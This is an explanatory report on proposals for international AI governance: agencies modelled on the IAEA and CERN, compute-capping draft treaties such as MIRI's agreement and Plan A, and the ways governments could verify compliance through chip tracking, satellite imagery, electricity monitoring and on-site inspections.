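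Certifying countries helps companies protect their secrets, because their own government's regulator examines them and the IAIO examines only the regulator. But the IAIO's experts would still need to understand frontier AI development. If a new algorithm let developers build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the experts would have to know about it to adjust the compute threshold. A government could recommend a lower threshold without giving its reasons, but other governments would then have less reason to agree.

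### Inspecting the developers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into nuclear facilities. It was founded in 1957, adopted its first inspection rules in 1961 and took on a leading role in 1968, when states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It now verifies compliance with that treaty, and it gained stronger powers in 1997. Governments could likewise found an AI agency before they agree on any limits and give it more to do later. But the IAEA took 40 years to reach its present form, and frontier AI changes within months.

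IAEA inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find. The agency's Board of Governors, which reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, considers the evidence and can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty.

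The OpenAI founders' version of the agency would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards and restrict how widely they release their models. The idea still has influential supporters. According to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general called in September 2026 for rules on AI like those on nuclear weapons.

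The IAEA has a serious flaw as a model for an AI agency, because under the NPT it verifies declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which are largely exempt, accepted this readily since they all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect every country except the United States and China, which it would have to inspect to be useful.

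*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects further objections. Private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in early nuclear technology, and no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments of the danger. Some critics would instead copy the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. An AI agency that did this would be more like ICAO.

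### Pooling research in a joint laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. Its member states pay according to their national income, each has one vote on its governing council, and its scientists publish their results. Ho and colleagues describe a similar project for AI safety, with its own engineers and large amounts of compute. The project would develop ways to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse.

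Such a project would need access to companies' models, and the companies might refuse it for fear that visiting researchers would copy the models. But researchers can test a model's behaviour without seeing its parameters, and those who study the parameters may not need the newest model. The project might also draw safety specialists away from the companies that most need them, although joint appointments could reduce that problem.

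Cost is another obstacle. In 2023 the open-source AI group LAION called for a shared public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. If those were H100s, the facility would have about 6% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Other proposals would have governments build frontier AI together and forbid everyone else to do so. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would impose a moratorium on all other such work. *Taking control* (2023) adds a global cap on compute and describes a site with an isolated network, security clearances and strict access controls. Member states would fund the laboratory and share the benefits, and others could freely develop narrower AI outside it. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed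 a similar "Island" for research on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported a "CERN for AI" for the last years before AGI.

Calling an international AI laboratory a "CERN for AI" is misleading if the laboratory is to have a monopoly, because CERN publishes its work and doesn't prevent others from doing physics. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it.

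A monopoly would end the race between companies and the resulting pressure to cut corners. It would also need strong inspections to find secret projects elsewhere, so it would face all the difficulties of an IAEA for AI, plus the problem of who controls the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. Wasil thinks such a laboratory would have perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years before rivalry between great powers undermined it, and should use that time to learn how to control superintelligence. Another critic, cited by Maas and Villalobos, fears central control over frontier AI would entrench the leading companies and have illiberal effects.

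### Sharing benefits and responding to emergencies

Most countries have no frontier developers to restrain, so they may care more about what an agency offers them. The IAEA, for example, holds a reserve of nuclear fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. Ho and colleagues sketch a partnership modelled on Gavi, which pools donors' money and negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in poor countries. An AI version would buy or develop models suited to local languages and needs, and could make access conditional on following safety rules. But a model capable enough to be valuable may also be dangerous, and access alone does little for a country that lacks electricity, trained staff or businesses able to use it.

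Benefit-sharing might also slow a race. Stafford and Trager argue that a state with no hope of catching up will gladly stop competing in exchange for access to the leader's technology. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". The effect probably doesn't apply to China, which is only months behind.

An emergency service would require less of governments. States or companies would report a serious incident, and the agency's staff would assess it, warn other countries and arrange help. The IAEA has a centre that does this for nuclear emergencies, and in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Another proposal would alert countries to dangerous AI systems, much as the police organisation Interpol uses "red notices" to alert its members to wanted people. In July 2026 the chair of a Chinese-hosted conference on AI governance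 called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*.

Such a service would depend on prompt reports from people who might prefer to hide their mistakes. It would also act only after something had gone wrong, which could be too late if an AI system was already copying itself across borders. Still, rivals could join it without limiting their own AI development, so it may be among the easiest of these functions to establish.

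### One agency or several

Governments could give all these jobs to one organisation or divide them among several. Cihon and colleagues compared a central body with what political scientists call a regime complex, a group of institutions with overlapping members and responsibilities. The World Trade Organization (WTO) largely centralises trade rules, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

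A central body can keep policies consistent where separate treaties might conflict. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took nearly three decades to correct this. A central body can also be powerful enough to influence other negotiations. Environmental negotiators, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. A single forum is also cheaper to attend, which matters to poor countries and charities that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

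Large organisations are slow to create and to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. Trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a 38% cut, though they also covered much harder subjects. A small group of like-minded states can often act sooner. If a central agency proves useless, it may discredit later attempts or block a better one, whereas several institutions are unlikely to fail at once.

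Companies would find a single agency easier to capture, because they could concentrate their lobbying on it. But dividing the work among several bodies may also favour powerful countries and companies, because they can afford to send representatives to every meeting.

With several agencies, governments could also forum shop, taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to escape a deadlocked forum and won a treaty banning the weapons.

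Legitimacy is harder to judge. An agency open to every state can claim to speak for the people whom AI affects, but broad membership tends to weaken the rules. For example, the negotiators of the Paris Agreement removed most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A club of allies could adopt stricter rules, and its members would trust each other with more secrets, but the countries it left out would have little reason to accept its authority. Some scholars consider a variety of institutions more legitimate than a single one because it leaves room for different principles and experiments.

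Cihon and colleagues favour a central body only if it is well designed, and warn that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. A single body may also suit some functions better than others. Separate scientific panels can correct each other's mistakes, but certifiers might compete by being lenient, and governments need to know whom to contact in an emergency.

So far governments have chosen to keep AI governance fragmented. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) quotes a description of the current arrangements as a "weak regime complex" and notes that companies facing conflicting national rules have no international body to resolve the conflict. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats as an emerging part of the same complex. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states to set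 up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Such oversight could range from a scientific panel to an inspectorate.

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes that states make voluntary commitments and strengthen them over time, as under the Paris Agreement. She would add mandatory incident reports, independent tests of dangerous systems and verification like that used for nuclear weapons. Technical bodies would keep the rules up to date, and political bodies would impose consequences on states that ignored their commitments. Palacio insists that the framework must not become a European project or an alliance against China. But the Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country partly because it demanded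 little, and the inspections and penalties she wants to add are what governments find hardest to accept.

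## Draft treaties that would limit frontier AI

Proposals for an international agency often leave open which rules it would enforce, but some researchers have tried to write them down. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Its fifteen articles would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Other designs would let development continue under supervision, halt it only if agreed danger signs appeared, or forbid a few specific dangers.

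### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The agreement would limit training by the number of operations it takes. The drafters describe their figures as best guesses that need further study:

- States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance.
- Developers could train below 10²² FLOP without asking anyone.
- Developers could give a model that already existed at most another 10²³ FLOP of training.

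This cap is strict. Trager and colleagues would require only a license for models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep running these models, but further training would be limited, because nobody can recall open-weight models but governments can stop developers from substantially improving them.

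To train a model of intermediate size, a developer would have to show the monitoring body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing at the training site, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The monitoring body could make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Because developers might train in secret, the agreement would also bring chips under supervision. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register of the chips, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and would treat a broken chip as a working one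 until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because in the drafters' own appendix governments locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day but take two years to search for those with 16 to 100.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members, a restriction similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

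The agreement would also restrict research. States would prohibit or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that lets developers train across scattered computers, or that improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work, but research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical skills. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. It remains unresolved whether this secrecy rule is constitutional.

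### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would decide by consensus, so each country would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the rules. Another MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same training limits, but its council would have 15 members (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states) and would decide most matters by majority.

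A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat had ended and refrain from annexing territory or seeking regime change. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

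The council would be badly placed to judge its only two members, the United States and China, because it decides by consensus. Either country could apparently block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected site on its territory. But a state could take Protective Action without the council's permission, and the council would review it afterwards. A serious dispute between the two countries would therefore depend on the kind of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, though with a clearer definition of what might provoke an attack. Members could also act against states that had never joined, but those states would have no duty under the agreement to tolerate an attack.

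A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time would have to remove or disable all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers can fail, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

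### The costs and a route in stages

Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new powers to centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. They accept these losses and risks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, but they admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

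They therefore sketch a six-stage route, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth, they would bring the full agreement into force. The fifth stage would be research into how to build superintelligence safely, and the sixth would be building it.

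The early steps resemble past arms control measures and would require little sacrifice. But nothing would oblige the two countries to move on to the next stage, and if they delayed, chips would spread and models would improve in the meantime.

### How a compute cap loses its force

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years into an agreement with a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model within the cap that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. After a little over four years, the compute needed would have fallen a hundredfold, so a developer could reach the capability the cap originally allowed with 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody checks training runs.

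The limit on unsupervised chips would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at this rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 81 days. To maintain the same protection, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters consider undesirable even if it were possible.

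This is why they want to restrict research. If the restrictions slowed the annual fall in compute needs from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold fall would take more than eleven years. A sudden discovery could still undo much of that delay. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

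The Technical Body's director could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore keep the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, even as better algorithms let developers train increasingly capable models under it. Under MIRI's 15-member version, a majority of the council could lower the cap.

### Plan A and its moving ceiling

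*AI 2040* describes a looser arrangement called Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan is written as a year-by-year story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown".

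*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post giving one contributor's own opinions, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train and sell models, under a ceiling on capability that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments would pause at AIs roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans, confine those AIs to secure data centres and have them work on making superintelligence safe. Around 2040, once the governments were certain that they could trust the AIs, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons.

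A ceiling on capability does not loosen as algorithms improve, because it applies no matter how few operations the training took. Scher and colleagues would also prefer such a ceiling, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Better algorithms would still help anyone hiding the remaining 1.5% of chips. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, after four years those chips could train a model that would have taken all the world's chips at the start. The project calculates that a hidden effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so it seems to assume much slower algorithmic progress. Under its plan for consumer hardware, if production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments might set tradable quotas or have manufacturers redesign the chips so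 that they could not train AI, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

The contributor's main worry about a longer halt is that the deal would collapse before anyone had used the time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. MIRI's agreement might have to last for decades.

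Plan A may itself be hard to enforce. Each side would be able to destroy the other's computing power, an arrangement its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear powers from attacking, would here deter a government from punishing a cheat, because the cheat could destroy that government's data centres in return.

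### Triggers and red lines

A government that doubts the danger might refuse any limit now but accept one that would apply only if the danger became visible, since it could expect that limit never to take effect. AI companies already make promises of this kind. OpenAI, for example, says in its safety framework that it will halt development of models with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In a conditional treaty, governments would agree on the danger signs in advance. If tests showed that a model could copy itself onto other computers without permission, for instance, every member would have to stop training more capable models.

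The warning might come too late, however. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must stop further training and have inspectors monitor how people use the model. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring use to be more invasive than stopping training. Unless governments had already registered their chips, they also could not check that others had stopped. A conditional treaty therefore needs, from the beginning, much of the monitoring MIRI proposes, even if it postpones the limits.

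Members would also have to agree that the danger sign had appeared. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of Plan A points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of an AI emergency might be the judgment of experts who are known for disagreeing. A country that was winning the race would have an incentive to believe the experts who saw no danger.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on clear, verifiable prohibitions on specific AI dangers by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign does not endorse a particular list, but its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on the uncontrolled release of AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and on systems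 that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Kokotajlo signed the call, although Plan A's last step would conflict with the nuclear example.

Some red lines are much easier to apply than others. A government can promise today to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, but a ban on AI that significantly improves itself would first need a definition of significant self-improvement, because developers already use their models to write code.

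The campaign suggests that a coalition of willing states could start without the great powers, as supporters of the landmine ban did. But prohibitions that neither the United States nor China accepted would not cover most frontier developers. The deadline is also about to pass, and Guterres is still asking states for a framework.

| Design | What it limits | Trigger | Who must join | How it ends |
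|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large chip clusters outside declared facilities, research that advances general AI | Entry into force | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Both agree that development is safe |
| Plan A | Capability of new models | A US–China deal, followed by a ceiling that rises in steps | United States and China, with others as near-voteless observers | Governments are certain that they can trust the AIs, around 2040 in the scenario |
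| Conditional treaty | Training of more capable models | A danger sign defined in advance | Every state with a frontier developer | Safeguards meet an agreed standard |
| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviours of AI | Entry into force of a future treaty | Willing states at first | No end specified |

### Who could lift the limits

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending MIRI's halt. Researchers would need years of success in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and a consensus that their methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. But the agreement contains no test for whether these conditions have been met, and the United States and China would both have to approve a change. Either could keep the halt in place if it expected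 to lose a renewed race, however good the evidence that the conditions had been met. Under MIRI's 15-member version, a majority could raise the cap over American or Chinese objections, but neither country is likely to accept that.

Plan A leaves such decisions to bargaining. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The critic of Plan A objects that international agreements are supposed to settle such disputes through procedures instead of threats. He doubts that either country would give a rival that much power over its economy without knowing how they would settle disputes. A co-author of the plan replied that even an unstructured deal would be much better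 than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. That may be true once a deal exists, but it does not make governments more likely to sign one.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the ability to verify the deal cannot explain why either state would keep accepting it as technology, leaders and relative power change.

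### Objections to limiting frontier AI

Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, a halt would needlessly delay medical treatments and economic growth. The contributor to Plan A shares some of this concern. He thinks blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and he notes that delay would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

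Scher and colleagues reply that a halt can be worthwhile even if superintelligence is not certain to cause a disaster. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They add that nuclear power regulators act against risks hundreds of times less likely. But those regulators have decades of engineering data, whereas the survey collected opinions about a technology that does not exist. The survey gives governments a reason to take the danger seriously, but they cannot use it to determine how many years of progress to give up.

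Latecomers have a different complaint, that MIRI's agreement would preserve the existing hierarchy, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons. An American company that had trained a model on 10²⁵ FLOP could continue to sell it, while a start-up in India could not normally train one on more than a tenth of that. The agreement would also initially give the two leading countries all the votes. Its supporters can answer that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger latecomers too, and that members could still obtain chips and run existing models. Plan A offers other countries more, including data centres on their territory, access to the new AIs and a share of the wealth they create. But those countries would have little say in the rules, and could do little if the United States and China later kept the benefits for themselves.

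Other critics fear the governments enforcing a treaty more than they fear AI. The critic of Plan A points out that officials would have physical access to nearly everything people asked AI to do, in a world where most work and politics depended on it. The plan would forbid companies to store some users' requests, but this protection would cover only a small share of total computing power, and the plan has no strong mechanism to make governments respect it. The plan's author replied that a race would probably lead to worse surveillance, and that under Plan A more companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public could see how they train it. He added that the plan would still work if it protected far more users' data and dropped its ban on new open-weight models.

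Scher and colleagues also argue that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They propose to limit abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly, making their work transparent and having several countries share control. These safeguards would work best if the governments distrusted each other. If the US and Chinese governments both wanted to read their citizens' requests to AI, each would have little reason to stop the other.

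## How compliance could be checked

A treaty that limits training needs verification, the collection of evidence that its parties are complying. A government might declare that no training run on its territory exceeded the limit. Other governments can rely on this only if they know where all the relevant chips are and what their owners did with them. Arms controllers call searching for undeclared chips a test of completeness, and checking that declared chips were used as reported a test of correctness.

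Both tests become harder as the limit falls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which contain a strict cap on training. The caps range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the MIRI agreement, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What a forbidden run would need

An H100 chip in a well-run cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the site needs 45 MW, about as much as 37,000 American homes use. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period needs about 320 chips and 0.45 MW.

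Newer chips need less power for the same work. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 draws 1.6 kW with cooling, so the larger run would take 52 MW. An air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s on 18 kW. On these servers, the run would need about 14,000 B200s and 33 MW. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers would reduce the power to about 27 MW.

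A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, though a run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. The longest run worth starting lasts 1/(h + a + s) years, where h, a and s are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates that is four and a half months. A treaty that slows progress gives a developer who cheats more time. Parshall assumes that a treaty like MIRI's would slow the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year (0.06, 0.41 and 0.03 as continuous rates), which would make the longest run about two years.

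The table assumes 1.4 kW per chip. For the two-year runs, it also assumes, as Parshall does, a less precise number format, which doubles each chip's speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | H100s for a two-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 20,000 | 28 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 2,000 | 2.8 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 200 | 0.28 MW |
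| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 20 | 0.03 MW |

### Following the chips from the factory

New AI chips are fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all of them and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already follow every new chip to a monitored data centre, as MIRI's agreement would require.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for even after further research. If those were as powerful as H100s, they could carry out about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, or 3,000 runs of 10²⁴. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced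 chips to China in 2024, more than four times as many as a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs.

Governments could start collecting chip sales records at once. These records show who bought which chips, information that companies consider sensitive, but they contain nothing about AI models. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways to check on exported chips and scores document checks low on effectiveness. Smugglers can forge papers, and many chips pass through small resellers who are hard to trace.

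Random return requests receive a high score. A government would pick chips by serial number and give the owner a day or two to deliver them to a nearby embassy, so inspectors wouldn't have to enter a data centre. If 5% of a company's chips had gone missing, a request for 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95 to the 59th power is about 0.05. But to have the same chance of detecting the loss of 320 chips from a stock of 320,000, the government would have to call in almost 3,000.

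Another highly rated method finds a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check reveals little except the location, and a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. However, the method works only once a chip is running and online, and a capable adversary might falsify the timing.

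Nvidia is developing such a system for its own chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They did not put this in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the feature could give attackers a new way into the chips. A treaty with China would also need an equivalent system for Huawei's chips, and servers that both governments trusted.

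### Satellite images and electricity

A state can use satellites to monitor another country without its permission. Arms control treaties count these among "national technical means", a state's own monitoring tools. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100 chips. The main sign is the cooling equipment. A data centre of that size fits into a 2,000-square-metre building but needs an array of cooling towers, which few buildings that small have. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container.

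The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site would be harder to find if a government were hiding it. Satellite images show only the outside of a building, so they reveal few secrets but also cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

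Satellites could easily detect a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer spread the work over two years, even the larger run would need less than 10 MW.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households use, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing time. Parshall found such a steady load in only 0.8% of a sample of larger commercial buildings. Utilities have used similar methods to find people stealing electricity. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing some 850 GWh a year at around 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

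This works less well if the chips share a meter with a factory or another large user. Inspectors would then have to visit possible sites at random. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could each hide 16 H100s. If a cheat uses k of them and inspectors visit a fraction f of all the sites, they miss every one with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. A two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 130 sites, so inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they visited 2.3% of all the sites during the run. That is fewer than 3,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency makes.

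The number of inspection visits rises to about 24,000 a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over 13 sites. By the same formula, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two sites, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors never overlook chips at a site they visit.

Lowering the limit adds far more work than demanding greater certainty. Going from 95% to 99% certainty requires about 1.4 times as many visits, while lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP requires nine times as many. How much certainty governments need depends on what a state gains by cheating and the penalty it faces if caught. If the gain is G and the penalty is P, a rational state cheats when its chance of getting caught is below G/(G + P). When the gain equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. When the gain is 19 times the penalty, inspectors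 need a 95% chance.

Much of the data already exists, because about 85% of commercial electricity meters in the United States are smart meters, which record use at least hourly. But the records also show when businesses operate, and some countries' privacy laws restrict access to them. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the data and leaves out sites that generate their own power. The US government could trust data from American utilities, but the Chinese government would probably want its own meters.

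In these results, the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's agreement is the hardest of the four to verify, so its drafters have to rely mainly on registering chips before anyone hides them. If governments tracked all new chips, a cheat could use only those it had hidden before the treaty began, so a register would be more useful the earlier they started it. A cap of 10²⁷ would be much easier to check, but it would allow models far beyond those the drafters consider safe.

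### Inside a declared data centre

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 32,000 H100s and says it uses them only to run existing models for customers. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and install cameras. They could start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that design checks like those the IAEA carries out at nuclear facilities could ensure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

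Inspections are the most intrusive kind of check, because visitors might learn about a company's methods or a government's secret work. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

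A chip looks the same whether it is training a model or running one, but a power meter can help to tell the difference. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so the data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer customers' requests have no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

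The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective one often escaped detection by the meter for five minutes at a time, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute. The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%, so an agency that monitored 1,000 data centres would investigate about one false alarm daily.

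Inspectors can own a meter of this kind, and it reveals almost nothing about the model. But Kimpson and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and other machines with a similar rhythm can trigger false detections. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used real measurements, but from an H200 chip rather than a whole data centre. Researchers are also working on ways to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without any processor that both sides must trust. The record would be evidence of how the owner had used the chips, which inspectors would still have to check against the rules.

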